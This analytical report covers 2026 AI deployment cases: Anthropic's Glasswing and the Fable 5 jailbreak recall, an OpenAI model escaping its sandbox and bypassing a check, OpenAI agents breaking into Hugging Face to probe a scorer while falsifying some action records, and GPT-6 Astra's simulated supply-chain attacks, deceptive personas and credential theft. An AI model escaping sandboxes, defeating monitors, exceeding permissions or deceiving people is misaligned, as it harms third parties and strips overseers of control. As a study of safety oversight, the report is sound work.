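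Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share lessons where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published the first results after 45.

On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

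### Found, disclosed and patched

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The May update does not include the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

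Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It publishes a count for each stage of this work. The Decoder (2026) reports the counts for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) those for 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
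| Disclosed to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

(The figures cover every level of severity. Those for November include flaws that other Claude models found.)

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a possible flaw as any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. It defines disclosure as a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after a project. Most of the reports, 3,225 of the 5,087 in November, went to them without an outside firm's review, partly because some maintainers had asked for this. It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have fixed it in their own code, even if users haven't installed the fix.

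*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the number of patches at 421 in late August, between these dates. The pace of repair therefore did not rise in five months. Maintainers fixed about 24 flaws a week over the summer and about 21 a week in the autumn, while Anthropic sent them roughly 150 new reports a week. The number of disclosed but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The dangerous part of this backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or trivial and Anthropic says it misses some unannounced fixes.

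Anthropic said in May that finding flaws was no longer the difficult part. Somebody still had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report, and design and release a fix. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably counts only patched bugs, since 455 of the 530 that Anthropic had disclosed by then were still unpatched.

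The outside firms were another bottleneck. By November they had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and fewer than a third of the flaws they confirmed had gone to maintainers. Delay also makes the work less useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so outsiders have to take most of its claims on trust for months. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, considers this "a big problem". He called the programme a fantastic PR move, thought the data was fishy, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

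Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding now and the finding itself later, so anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding since publishing its hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that the totals are right.

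Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found problems with both. Among the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic's headline count of 421 patches didn't match the ledger, which marked 202 findings as fixed. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but Garrity also calls tools like Claude incredibly valuable for finding bugs.

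The evidence that Mythos Preview could find many real flaws is good, since outside firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed and maintainers have fixed hundreds. The model's lead over others is harder to measure. Mozilla's comparison doesn't show how much effort went into each search, so the British institute's cyber ranges are better evidence of an improvement in ability. But the ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which is a different skill from finding a flaw.

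### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic protected Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Mythos 5 had fewer of these restrictions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

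A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some disguised ones. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifier to also block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn of Anthropic admitted that the company would block some legitimate requests at first (Nolan, 2026).

Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, though Quartz (2026) reports that the UK institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic also began keeping data from customers' use of Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic's Glasswing posts had called for far stronger safeguards without saying how it would measure them, so outsiders could not tell whether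 Fable 5 had met a standard or Anthropic had simply decided it was ready.

The public release lasted three days. On Friday 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was one of the launch partners. They had found wording for prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that many could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues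 that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop the whole industry from releasing anything. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but if its tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no help that they couldn't get elsewhere. That also gives Schneier some support, since weaker models could evidently find some of the flaws that Fable 5 found. The case for restricting Mythos Preview depended on harder flaws and complete attacks, which Amazon's report did not include.

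Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

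Anthropic withdrew both models within hours, but the measure was clumsy because it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

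### What a restricted model can't teach

While only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, the public could learn that such a model existed but not how people would use one. The public quickly learned more when Fable 5 launched. Researchers objected that Anthropic was secretly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's retreat one day after the release. Hidden limits are a particular problem for outside researchers, who may mistake them for limits on what the model can do.

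Still, people didn't need to use Mythos Preview to benefit from a safer browser. Governments seem to have learned from the model too, though few officials can have tried it. President Trump's administration issued an executive order on advanced AI and security eight weeks after the April announcement, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach. A partner's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, so a limited trial of the safeguarded model might have revealed it without a public launch.

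### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI chose to admit far more people. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that OpenAI was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and named iterative deployment among the principles behind it. Participants could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. Applicants had to prove who they were, and OpenAI monitored use. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

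Everyone else could use a version of the model with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. OpenAI offered several levels of access to GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders met fewer refusals but still could not get help with real attacks. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, in June and July 2026.

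Lehane's example points to the main weakness of Anthropic's selection. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but even after the June expansion it had admitted only about 200 organisations. Large companies have a good claim to go first, because a fix from Microsoft or Apple protects everybody who installs it. But a water utility may run old or unusual software that none of these companies maintains. Open-source volunteers also got little help compared with the effort that went into finding flaws. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source organisations, although partners could use some of the credits to write fixes.

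OpenAI's broader access carries its own risks. Someone who passes an identity check may still misuse the model, and criminals can steal a vetted user's account. The companies' models also differed in capability. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview came first in two new academic tests of writing exploits, so OpenAI probably had less reason to restrict access in April.

Anthropic and OpenAI soon converged on similar approaches. Anthropic offered Fable 5, a guarded model for the public, and Mythos 5, a less restricted one for vetted users. In September OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions, and in October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

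### How long the head start lasts

A restricted release gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards. A rival could provide one, or thieves could steal one. At the latest, the head start ends when open-weight models, which nobody can restrict to vetted users, match the restricted model's cyber skills. That may happen sooner or later than they match its general ability.

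In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and that some could release them without safeguards. Open-weight models may take longer to reach that level than the fastest of these rivals, but they were already useful for simpler work. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among those that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report.

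If open-source maintainers keep fixing the flaws Anthropic disclosed at the same rate as since May, they will have fixed about 730 by early December and about 1,300 by June 2027. They already had more than 5,000 reports in November, so most of the reported flaws will still be unpatched in June 2027, unless the work speeds up or most of the reports prove unimportant.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about ten times its usual number, according to CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the *New York Times*.

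Fixing software this quickly also carries risks. In November, a series of failures in the United States disrupted banks, flights, Microsoft's email and an internal network at the National Security Agency. CNews says that faulty security updates caused most of them. The companies gave more varied explanations, and Microsoft denied any connection with AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only the agency's outage had been publicly tied to AI. Staff there were installing fixes for a flaw that researchers had discovered with substantial help from AI.

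NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the security writer Nicole Perlroth, who warned that attackers can now find and exploit flaws far faster than software makers can fix them. If she is right, defenders have to choose between leaving a known flaw open for longer and installing a barely tested fix. Specialists cited by CNews say that most real attacks still use old flaws that organisations had failed to patch before 2026. Early access to Mythos Preview doesn't help those organisations until they install the updates they already have.

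## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: learning before public release

Selected organisations outside Anthropic used Mythos Preview before the public did. In 2026 OpenAI also learned from a model that only its own staff could use. In a post of 20 July, OpenAI presents this internal deployment as a case of iterative deployment.

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Previous models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its limits. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior.

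### What staff found and how OpenAI responded

One example came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on a public website. Its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted the entry.

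OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The leak seems to have done no harm, and OpenAI's model had conflicting instructions. But OpenAI could not take the idea back, just as it could not take back the weights of GPT-2 after releasing them.

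In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. When an automatic check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard that judges each action separately isn't enough, because every action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

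OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and said on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

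OpenAI did not publish how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. That might not be low severity for someone with work running on the machine. The replays covered known failures, so they don't measure how well the safeguards handle new ones.

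OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That stretches the term, because OpenAI learned from a few users before giving the same model to more people. Still, several conditions that iterative deployment depends on were met unusually well. The failures were visible, the company could stop them at once, and it had time to fix problems before anyone outside the company depended on the model.

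### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that post, it was discovering that some of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials and other data.

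Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

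The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible to complete in the required way. The agents soon found other ways to produce the proof, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The investigators believe the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

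This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The difference matters for prevention. An agent trying only to get an answer should stop once it has one, but many of these agents already had theirs and continued for days.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and some refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered warning a human, and none of them sent a warning.

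### Which models were involved

OpenAI has not said that the long-running model took part in the attack, so the two episodes may involve different models.

| Model | How OpenAI was using it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model from the July post | Limited internal use and testing | Unwanted actions, after which OpenAI paused access |
| Internal research model trained to be highly persistent | Cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards | About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack |
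| GPT-5.6 Sol, also a commercial product | The same tests, with reduced safeguards | About 5 percent of the agents in the attack |
| A model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, not meant for release | A separate test run | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |

The first two models may be related, since both were persistent and neither was public, but the dates weakly suggest that they are different. The research model behind the attack came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June, while the long-running model had produced its geometry result by about 20 May. OpenAI also treated them differently. On 20 July it described how it had restored access to the long-running model, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

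The settings also differed. The July post is mostly about a model that staff used under monitoring. The attack happened during tests of how dangerous the models could be, so OpenAI had turned off some of their usual protections. In both episodes, models persisted in getting around restrictions, and the question is whether OpenAI applied what it had learned about that behaviour in one setting to the other.

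### Whether the lesson carried over

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that before the attack the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools, and the ExploitGym tests were among those it did not monitor.

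OpenAI also said on 21 July that it had deliberately left the safeguards from the previous day's post off during these tests. Switching off some safeguards makes sense, because a model that refuses to attack will score badly on a test of attacking, and the developer will learn little about what it could do without those refusals. But a monitor that only watches and alerts people would not have lowered the score. According to the July post, OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier, so it probably had a monitor for whole sequences of action before the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

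The difference between use and testing is a weaker excuse for OpenAI overlooking tests than it seems, because the company already had an example of a persistent model leaving its sandbox during a test. The contest entry that the long-running model published was part of an internal evaluation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for and had expanded its monitoring. Even so, the estimate suggests that the company had much of the technology it needed but had not used it widely enough.

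A better monitor might not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had already seen several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on them. The technical report gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
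| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | Responders advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity made a shared internal service unavailable | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
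| 19–20 July | An alert revealed agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face |

The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages in May and responders had traced them to the tests in June. So the lesson did not pass between teams, though that should have been easier within one company than between companies or from a developer to a legislature. The person who notices a failure must also be able to recognise its importance and stop the work.

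After the attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If staff can't rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. In the attack, agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face worker to controlling machines in several parts of its network. A response within an hour would probably have been quick enough to limit the damage, though faster agents might leave less time.

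The new rules came 12 weeks after the first clear signs in late May and five weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a post eight days later, OpenAI described them as a response both to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it is hard to tell how much the attack alone would have changed OpenAI's practice.

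OpenAI also found that a model's behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate of such compromises by a factor of more than 100. That is good for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a model's good behaviour in the product is weak evidence of how it will behave in a test without those protections.

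The monitors are also vulnerable if agents tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The agents showed no sign of disguising their written reasoning. OpenAI relies on reading that reasoning, and it can't assume that later models won't disguise it.

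### What a few internal users can discover

OpenAI found the long-running model's faults while few people were using it, so it could withdraw the model without breaking a customer's product or provoking a protest like the one over GPT-4o. OpenAI also had a record of what the model had done and could compare it with what each user had asked for. Releasing the model to the public first would have exposed many more people's files and accounts to the same mistakes.

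A small group is more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If a model breaks a restriction in one of every 50 long sessions, a group that runs 100 sessions has about an 87 percent chance of seeing this at least once. A small group would probably miss a much rarer problem, such as the signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI's staff also differ from ordinary users. They give a model difficult technical work and know how to read its logs, so they are good at noticing when it leaves its sandbox. Their use is less likely to show how the model affects a lonely teenager or a patient asking for medical advice. Internal deployment can therefore remove some faults before release, but it does not replace what a developer learns from public use.

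Pausing a model's internal use also affects different people than pausing a public release. Customers don't complain, but the company's own research slows, and OpenAI said its new controls had caused great cost and delays. Staff who depend on the model for their work may have good reasons to want it back quickly, and nobody outside the company can judge whether they restored it too soon.

### What outsiders could not see

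Only the developer learns directly from internal use. Outside researchers and the public, who are also supposed to learn from iterative deployment, have to wait for the company to tell them what it found. In its July post, OpenAI usefully warned other developers that tests designed for short tasks can miss the faults of long-running models. But the post did not include the date of the pause, the number of users or the rate of unwanted actions, so other laboratories could not tell how common the problem was.

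Outsiders learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Had the agents entered a company with weaker security, OpenAI might still have found the activity from its alert on 19 July, but the public would have depended on OpenAI to report it, which is a fragile arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

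Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has an interest in openness because his company's business is sharing models, but OpenAI's agents had also entered his company's systems.

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine about 1,300 transcripts, which the researchers thought set an excellent precedent. They took no payment for the assessment but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. Without their report, the public would have had only OpenAI's description. The report corrected the first account of the agents' motive and made it much clearer how the agents had worked together.

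The investigation still had narrow limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or the training that had produced the behaviour. They wrote that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some of their judgements, though they stood by their conclusions.

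They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warned that this model, which had taken part in the attack, made errors and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. They also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that no outsider could repeat the experiment.

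According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI has published some evidence on the first question, finding that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If training rewarded such behaviour, closing the gaps in the sandbox would leave the tendency in place, so outsiders would need to examine the training too. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of similar message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

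### Harm before release

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and neither had the owners of four accounts on other services that the agents used during the attack. Like the people who appeared in Sora's videos without joining the app, they were harmed while OpenAI was learning about its technology. In this case, though, the public had never had access to the main model.

This undermines an assumption behind what Gans calls "lab learning", that testing a technology before anyone adopts it puts nobody at risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a laboratory test, but they could affect the world outside it. When a model has tools and a possible route to the internet, the number of people who use it no longer indicates how many people its mistakes can affect.

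Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, argued in 2025 that internal deployment needs its own oversight. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, notes that a company may use its most capable models long before anyone else sees them, while many rules and safeguards take effect only at public release. The group was especially concerned about models that help build their successors. A model with hidden aims could misuse its access to the company's systems, or a few people could gain great power from rapid progress that nobody outside the company knew about.

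Apollo's proposals included rules on which staff and systems may use a model and for what purpose, controls for models that might deceive their developers, and a body to oversee internal use. Apollo also wanted companies to share some information with governments and prepare with them for emergencies. These measures would not require a company to publish commercial secrets or release a dangerous model.

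The events of 2026 strengthen the case for such oversight, but they also show that it should cover more than "internal deployment". OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but the attack came from evaluations, and the earlier warnings came partly from training. An overseer responsible only for models doing real work inside the company could therefore have found nothing wrong on 10 July.

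An overseer would also need enough authority to act on what it learned. After the attack, OpenAI briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. In June, however, the staff on call had made the decision to let the test run continue.

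## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: releases delayed and withheld

On 7 August 2026, less than four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had come to this view only the night before, after a few days of tests.

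Critical is one level above High in the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered this situation. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

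| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical and paused some internal work with it |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
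| September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI announced the Critical rating when it already believed that its safeguards were good enough, and it began the release two days later, so the rating did not itself delay the release. OpenAI released the model in stages. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers followed over the next days. The company initially restricted the advanced cyber functions, which were the most dangerous, to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

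### How large a step Astra was

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

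Outside testing by the security company Irregular also found a large gain. Irregular gave both models tasks against real, current software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy tasks rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra, and on medium tasks from 15 to 30 percent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Half of Astra's successful runs took less than about 43 hours, and the typical cost was $429.

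AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Because of these conditions, the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. Still, someone who had studied only Sol's attempts would have missed the difference it revealed between two successive models. AISI published the result on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release.

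### What OpenAI fixed after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that lessons from the attack had shaped its safeguards. Some of the safeguards clearly reflected those lessons. OpenAI had failed to monitor the tests in which the attack took place, and it now monitored all use of Astra with tools, including by customers. It also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it. These measures were in place less than eight weeks after the attack.

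It is harder to tell whether Astra itself behaved better. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol 59 percent. If those figures held in use, about a fifth as many attempts would succeed against Astra as against Sol. But part of the gap comes from how OpenAI builds such tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. As a check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

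The test most closely connected with Hugging Face used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents had been attempting in July. OpenAI added honeypots, tempting targets in the security systems around each task, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing the work. Without the safeguards that protect the public product, Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also solved some of the tasks honestly, so it hadn't simply given up. (OpenAI's launch announcement, two days later, gives 48 percent for Sol in what appears to be the same test.)

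A model that does nothing wrong in *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym in July, and a 3 percent failure rate would mean 300 failures for every 10,000 agents.

A clean result also does not show how the model would behave in other settings. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and which alignment tests it had built only after training. This matters because a model trained on situations similar to those in a test may have learned to handle only those. OpenAI also warned in the revision that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This was a useful correction,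 but it came six days after the release began.

OpenAI has broader evidence from ordinary work. It simulated 54,218 programming tasks like those its staff give the models, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, against 73 for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes some of Astra's 34 cases. In one, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, despite receiving fewer flags overall. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects on principle to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from everyday tasks. That seems fair, since the Hugging Face attack did not happen during everyday work.

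### A different test with the opposite result

AISI also used what was known about earlier incidents, including one of its own, to design a new test, which it ran on Astra before the public release. In 10 of 122 cyber test runs between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond what AISI had allowed. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents that summer.

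AISI published the primary report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the real target depends on. AISI asked each model to complete a cyber evaluation and observed whether it would attack outsiders to succeed. Other language models simulated the computers, websites and people, so nothing the model did could reach a real system.

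Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviewers who had correctly spotted a problem. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still sometimes completed attacks on targets elsewhere on the simulated internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

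| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents behind it | The attack on Hugging Face | Several incidents during cyber tests at different organisations |
| The temptation | Security systems around a very hard task | Outside software that could offer a way to the goal |
| What counts as failure | Trying to reach the honeypots | Completing a supply-chain attack |
| Protections | No safeguards that could intervene | Cyber classifiers off |
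| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

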